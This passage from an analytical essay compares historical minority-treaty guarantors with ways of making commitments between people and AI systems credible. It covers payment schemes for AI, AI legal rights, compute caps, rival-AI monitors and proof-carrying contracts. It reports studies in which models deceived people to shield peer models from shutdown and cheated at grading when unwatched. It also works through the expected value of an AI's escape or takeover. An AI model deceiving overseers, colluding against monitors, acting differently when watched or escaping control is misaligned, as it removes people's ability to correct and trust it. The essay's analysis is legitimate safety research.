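| The guarantor can withdraw benefits repeatedly | Moderate | Kelley shows that the prospect of membership changes policy. There is little systematic evidence on benefits that a guarantor can stop and restart. |
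| Each side can retaliate against a minority the other values | Mixed | It probably restrained Germany in Upper Silesia but did not protect the Greeks of Istanbul. It also threatens innocent people. |
| The guarantor has no claim on the territory | Moderate | Jenne's comparisons and Turkey's conduct in Cyprus support it, but there are few cases, and regional peace may explain some of them. |
| The protected party can bring its own complaint | Weak to moderate | It brings more breaches to light and removes the need for a government sponsor. No study isolates its effect on compliance. |

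## Who could guarantee promises between humanity and AI

In the historical cases, states or bodies they had set up guaranteed promises between groups of people. Some researchers now ask whether promises between people and AI systems would need guarantors too. The answer depends partly on which side is stronger. Today people own AI systems and can switch them off or retrain them, so an AI system has reason to doubt what people promise it. If AI systems become more powerful than people, humanity will be the protected party.

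A commitment problem can arise whenever an AI system pursues goals and adjusts its behavior to what it expects others to do, whether or not the system is conscious. Writing on the subject mostly concerns misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended.

### Paying an AI system through people it trusts

A company might suspect that its AI system is misaligned and still want honest work from it. The company could offer a reward, such as money the system could later spend on its own goals. But an AI system cannot own money or go to court, and the company could delete it once the work was done.

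Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggested a way around this that needs no new laws. The proposal appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, and grew out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. It works as follows:

1. The AI system names several people whom it trusts to keep a promise, preferably in different countries.
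2. The company signs a separate contract with each of them. The person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company. The company agrees to pay the person if it can verify that the system was safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and that it would spend the money acceptably.
3. Each person promises the AI system to spend the money as it asks. No court could enforce this promise.
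4. If the company refuses to pay, the person sues it and spends any settlement as the system asks.

The contract includes the public recommendation because a contract normally has to oblige both sides to do something. The AI system needs to trust the people it named and to expect courts to enforce a contract between a person and a company, as they routinely do. It does not have to trust the company or expect judges to recognize its own rights.

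Naming several people spreads the risk. If each of five people has an 80 percent chance of keeping their word, the system would control 80 percent of the money on average. If they decide independently, the chance that all five break their word is 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000. But a law against such payments, or the company's bankruptcy, would stop all five at once.

Buck Shlegeris and two colleagues proposed a variation in which a foundation's trustees would represent the interests of AI systems, so that the systems would mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that an escrow agent hold the money, which would remove the temptation to keep it.

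A harder problem, raised by another commenter, Mikhail Samin, is that the AI system may not be able to tell whether the contracts exist, because the company controls most of what the system sees and could fake the evidence. Poland's minorities, by contrast, could read their treaty in print. Nardo had no clever solution but thought deception would be difficult if the system worked freely on the internet, where the company would have to fake far more. David Manheim, another researcher, replied that this freedom would also make the system harder for people to monitor.

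Even a believable reward may be too small to secure cooperation. Suppose an AI system values the reward at 100 and a successful escape from human control at 1,000, and gets nothing if an escape fails. With a 5 percent chance of success, an attempt has an expected value of 50, so the system should cooperate if it thinks it is more likely than not to receive the reward. With a 15 percent chance, an attempt has an expected value of 150, more than even a guaranteed reward. Nardo therefore limits the scheme to systems that are not yet strong enough to take over.

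### Contract and property rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein go further and propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage in their own names, as corporations do. They argue that this would make people safer.

In the model, people and a misaligned AI system each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Numbers represent the value of each choice.

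| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI system 0 |
| People leave it alone | People 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that people could avoid conflict with AI systems by promising not to delete them. Such a promise would benefit the AI systems but leave people worse off, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later. A contract not to fight would fail too, because whoever won the fight would control the courts or have destroyed them. A court can guarantee a contract only if neither side can capture the court.

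A court, however, could handle any dispute over a small trade, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a successful surprise attack, and it can keep trading.

The model does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is worth more. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the loss per trade stays below 0.06 percent. The same calculation applies if there is a small chance after each trade that the partnership will end, for instance because the AI system no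 longer needs anything people can offer.

Trade also does not remove the danger of a preemptive attack, as the paper acknowledges. Each side should still attack if it is sure that the other will. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only when the other side is less than 50 percent likely to attack. Legal rights could help by showing that people intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that people have. They think rights to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their workings private would make people less safe, because an AI system could use these rights to gain power quickly or secretly.

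They argue that trade could remain worthwhile even if AI systems became better than people at every task. A system short of computer chips might still pay people to maintain its machines, since its own computing time would be more valuable for other work. But if energy were the scarce resource, the system might do better to take the energy that keeps people alive. They accept that trade would not restrain a system able to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

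### Would the courts be fair, and should people make such promises?

People write the laws and serve as judges. Raphael Roche, commenting on Nardo's proposal, argued that an AI system would have good reason to doubt that human courts would treat it fairly in a dispute with a human. Salib and Goldstein partly answer this concern by noting that governments enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote, and rarely tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the whole country gains from their business.

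This is convincing for ordinary commerce but less so when the majority feels threatened. Even a fair judge must apply whatever law the legislature leaves in force, and in 1879 Romania's parliament kept nearly all Jews from becoming citizens by rewriting the naturalization rules. Nardo's scheme offers some protection because the plaintiff is a person, but a legislature could ban the contracts. An AI system could not then appeal to anyone outside human society, whereas Greece could take the dispute over Albania's minority schools to The Hague. Nardo has since come to think that the reputations of particular people would do more than any legal device to make the promises believable.

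Stephen Fowler, another commenter, thinks people should not make such promises at all. He argues that if safety depends on bribing an AI system for a few years, something has already gone badly wrong. In his view, prominent researchers would come to feel obligations to a nonhuman system, which a manipulative system could exploit, and individual researchers might start negotiating on their own. He also fears that methods for making promises believable would make blackmail more believable.

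Defenders reply that things may have gone wrong, and that an AI system with an acceptable offer is less likely to do something desperate. An AI system that expects to be deleted however it behaves has little reason to behave well, just as a government that expects punishment whether or not it keeps its word has little reason to keep it.

Fowler's objection is strongest against private deals and promises that would give a misaligned system power. It is weaker against a published offer of modest rewards that people would pay only once they could reliably control such systems. Nardo would withhold large resources until then, but would donate $100 to a malaria charity at an AI system's request to show that people keep their word.

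### If AI systems become the stronger party

Suppose AI systems promise to leave people their lives, their property and some control over their own affairs, and then come to run most of the economy and the armed forces. The table compares six possible guarantors of that promise.

| Guarantor | Who detects a breach | Who decides | What it can do | What it gains by acting | Could it side with AI? |
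|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and international bodies | Inspectors, while they have access | Governments | Limit AI development, shut systems down | Its own survival | Yes, if a government relies on AI against its rivals |
| Rival AI systems | Other AI systems | The rivals, or people they alert | Report, refuse to cooperate, fight | A reward, or a weaker competitor | Yes, by colluding |
| A shared legal order | Anyone with a claim | Courts that AI systems also use | Award damages, cut off trade | Safer property for its members | Yes, if the members agree to exclude people |
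| Proof-carrying contracts | A checking program, before the act | The program, under terms fixed in advance | Block the act, hold back payment | Nothing | Not by choice, but someone could replace or bypass the program |
| An AI guardian | The guardian | The guardian | Anything within its power | Whatever its training made it value | Yes, if its training went wrong |
| Powers beyond Earth | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly a great deal | Unknown | Yes |

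### States that act early

Governments still control armies, courts and power supplies. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's theory of war to AI and argues that rapid shifts in power are especially dangerous, because neither side can trust terms that the stronger one will soon be able to rewrite. The paper proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully and capping their growth. An international body could do this by inspecting large computing centers and limiting what developers train there.

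A cap on AI systems would work mainly by preventing them from becoming the stronger party. Governments could not easily restore the cap after the systems had passed it. The Great Powers faced the same difficulty in 1880, when they could not realistically withdraw their recognition of Romania.

Governments have a strong interest in human survival, but they also compete with each other. A state that expects the first very powerful AI system to bring military victory may fear a rival's system more than its own. Inspections could ease that fear, but they might reveal military or commercial secrets, so governments may refuse them. A single large state outside the agreement could break the cap. A government whose army already depended on AI systems would be a poor guarantor against them.

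### Rival AI systems that watch one another

The writer David Brin has proposed dividing AI into separate, identifiable systems that compete and have an incentive to expose one another's misconduct. Rivalry between powerful people and institutions has often protected weaker ones in this way. AI systems could also check one another's work much faster than human inspectors.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One system could earn a bounty for reporting suspicious behavior by another. Separate monitors could watch prices and messages without taking part in the market, and others could disturb the market to see whether hidden cooperation survived. A fair chance of detection might be enough to deter collusion, and increasing that chance corresponds to raising *q* in the earlier model.

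The main danger is that the monitors will also collude. If five independent systems each have a 50 percent chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one reports it is about 97 percent. If all five are copies of one model and react identically, that chance is only 50 percent. Systems from different companies may also miss the same breaches, because developers use similar data and methods.

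Experiments give mixed evidence about whether AI systems would report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, who gave AI agents tasks in which they came across staged misconduct. Some agents reported it to outsiders without being told to, but reporting rates varied widely between models and depended on how the task was set up. The staged wrongdoers were people and companies, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI systems would report one another.

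Tests that put another AI system at risk have been less encouraging. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown, including by deceiving people. They did this even for a model they recognized as uncooperative, and more often for a cooperative one. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the instructions had not mentioned protecting other models. In a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or showing "something resembling AI solidarity".

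These situations were artificial, and protecting a model from shutdown is different from helping it attack people. But the results matter for any plan in which AI systems report one another, because a serious report would most likely lead to shutdown. Relying on such monitors would be a little like relying on Greece alone to protect the Turkish Cypriots, since the guarantor might favor the side it is supposed to restrain.

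Rival AI systems could also harm people without colluding against them, by fighting over resources that people need or agreeing to divide them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers agents that make commitments the other side can verify, perhaps through a server that both trust. If AI systems could bind themselves this way but people could not take part, the systems might find it easier to make peace with one another than to keep their promises to people.

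### A law that AI systems need for themselves

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that sharing a good system of law with future robots matters more than giving them the right values. He compared choosing robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they need the locals to respect property but not to share their tastes. If AI systems used the same law among themselves as with people, people could live on their savings in a much richer economy.

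AI systems would probably want some such law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with people and with one another. AI systems that plotted to seize all human property would risk punishment if they were exposed before they had a majority. If they succeeded, they would show that a majority can safely rob a weaker group, and many of the systems that took part would have to wonder whether they were next. Those systems would therefore have a stake (*v*) in protecting people even if they did not care about people.

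The clear line between people and AI systems weakens this argument. Robbing people need not threaten any AI system if all of them expect the robbery to stop at that line. Romania denied its Jews equal rights for decades without making other Romanians fear for their own citizenship. Many kinds of AI system and close business ties between them and people might blur the line, while separate laws for people and AI would make it sharper.

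AI systems could also ruin people while staying within the law, by taxing human property heavily or outwitting people in one bargain after another. If a single system became stronger than all the others together, it would not need the law's protection and would have little reason to uphold the law.

### Contracts that a machine enforces in advance

Law usually punishes a breach after it happens. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to prevent an AI agent from committing one. The parties write their contract in a formal language. The agent runs inside a sealed system called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will comply with the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if the proof is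 correct.

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. If it has already committed 900 euros, it cannot produce a valid proof for a 1,200-euro booking, because the total would be 2,100. The Airlock does not need to determine whether the agent is dishonest or has made a mistake.

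The arrangement also protects the agent's side. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee and releases it once the agent proves that the bookings are complete and the visa has arrived, so the family cannot refuse to pay. The same method could make the company's promise in Nardo's scheme more believable, although a person would still have to receive the money.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold whatever the agent intends, provided that the checking program and the rest of the Airlock's software work correctly, the descriptions of what each tool does are accurate, and the agent has no other way to act on whatever the contract protects. The proof also doesn't help if the contract is badly written. A rule about euros is easy to state exactly, but nobody has a formal definition of respecting human self-government. For terms that call for judgment, such as a hotel's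 quality, the parties appoint an expert in advance, which may be another AI model, so the contract depends on the quality of that expert's judgment.

A proof-carrying contract is therefore a good guarantor for limited tasks, and it has no interests of its own. But it is a poor guarantor for humanity as a whole, because an AI system that controlled the power supply, the chip factories or the engineers could act outside the Airlock unless somebody stronger kept it inside.

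### An AI guardian, or someone farther away

Bostrom (2024) points out in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. Some people have hoped to build one. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, that would watch the world for dangerous technology and prevent its use. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals and would eventually hand over control to a more intelligent successor.

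A guardian of this kind could act quickly and would not need a dozen governments to agree. A state that acts as guarantor always has other interests, but the developers of such a guardian could try to train it to care about the promise itself and not to want territory or trade concessions.

An AI guardian that enforced these promises would have to be stronger than the AI systems it restrained, so nobody could restrain the guardian. Its developers might have made a mistake in its training or secretly trained it to favor themselves. Even a guardian that worked as its developers intended might decide that people were safest with very little freedom. People would then depend on the guardian's promise, which they could not enforce either. Several guardians with different developers would reduce the risk from a single mistake, but they might collude or disagree when they had to act.

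Bostrom considers much more distant powers. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings or civilizations with the most influence at the largest scale. They might be advanced aliens, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. They might care how we and our AI systems behave, and might reward or punish conduct even in places they could not reach directly. They could predict what others would do there and adjust their own actions in places those others cared about. An AI system that took this possibility seriously might treat people well as a precaution.

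Bostrom argues that we should build AI that respects the cosmic host's norms, and that an exclusive concern for human welfare may be unwise. He does not present the host as humanity's protector. Nobody knows what those norms are or how to complain to the host, and it might prefer the AI systems to humans. At most, the possibility that a host exists gives a cautious AI system one more reason for restraint.

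### Where the analogy with states fails

Goldstein suggests that people and AI systems might resemble two ethnic groups in one country, a situation similar to the one the minority treaties addressed. The comparison helps us ask who would act and why, but it fails in several ways.

An AI system can copy itself, and it is unclear whether a promise to one system covers its copies. The treaty of 1919 did not raise this question, because Poland in 1925 was recognizably the same state that had signed it. If the promise covers copies, the system could claim a thousand rewards by copying itself a thousand times. If it does not, a company could avoid payment by deleting the original and running a copy. South Tyrol divides public jobs according to the size of each language group, a rule that would be useless if one group could double its numbers overnight. Copying also weakens punishment, because a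 court might shut down one copy while the others kept pursuing the same goal.

AI systems may also gain power too quickly for a guarantor to respond. The German settlers in Poland waited 22 months between their petition and the Permanent Court's opinion, and Poland was not much stronger by then. If an AI system's capabilities doubled every six months, it would become about 13 times as capable over the same period. A guarantor of promises by AI would have to prevent breaches or respond almost at once, and would probably need its own AI systems to do so.

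The deepest difference between minorities and AI systems is that training shapes what an AI system wants. Governments have tried to assimilate minorities, but Poland had no quick way to make its German citizens prefer Polish schools. A developer could break a promise to an AI system and then retrain the system not to object, so an outsider would learn very little from its later consent. Any guarantor of promises to AI would have to control retraining, or at least keep an unaltered copy of the system to consult.

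Simulated breaches might also help people decide whether to rely on an AI system as a guarantor. Researchers can run thousands of these tests in advance, whereas historians of alliances can study only the promises that somebody challenged. But a system may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In the experiments Song described to Fortune, some models graded another model honestly when they seemed to believe people were watching, and cheated when they did not.

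Finally, people and AI systems have few of the same things to lose. Germany spared the Jews of Upper Silesia largely because Poland could retaliate against the Germans on its side of the border. Goldstein notes that states at war can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may have neither. He suggests granting them territory so that both sides have something similar to protect. Territory might make it easier to agree on limits to a conflict, but it would also give AI systems a base to fight from.
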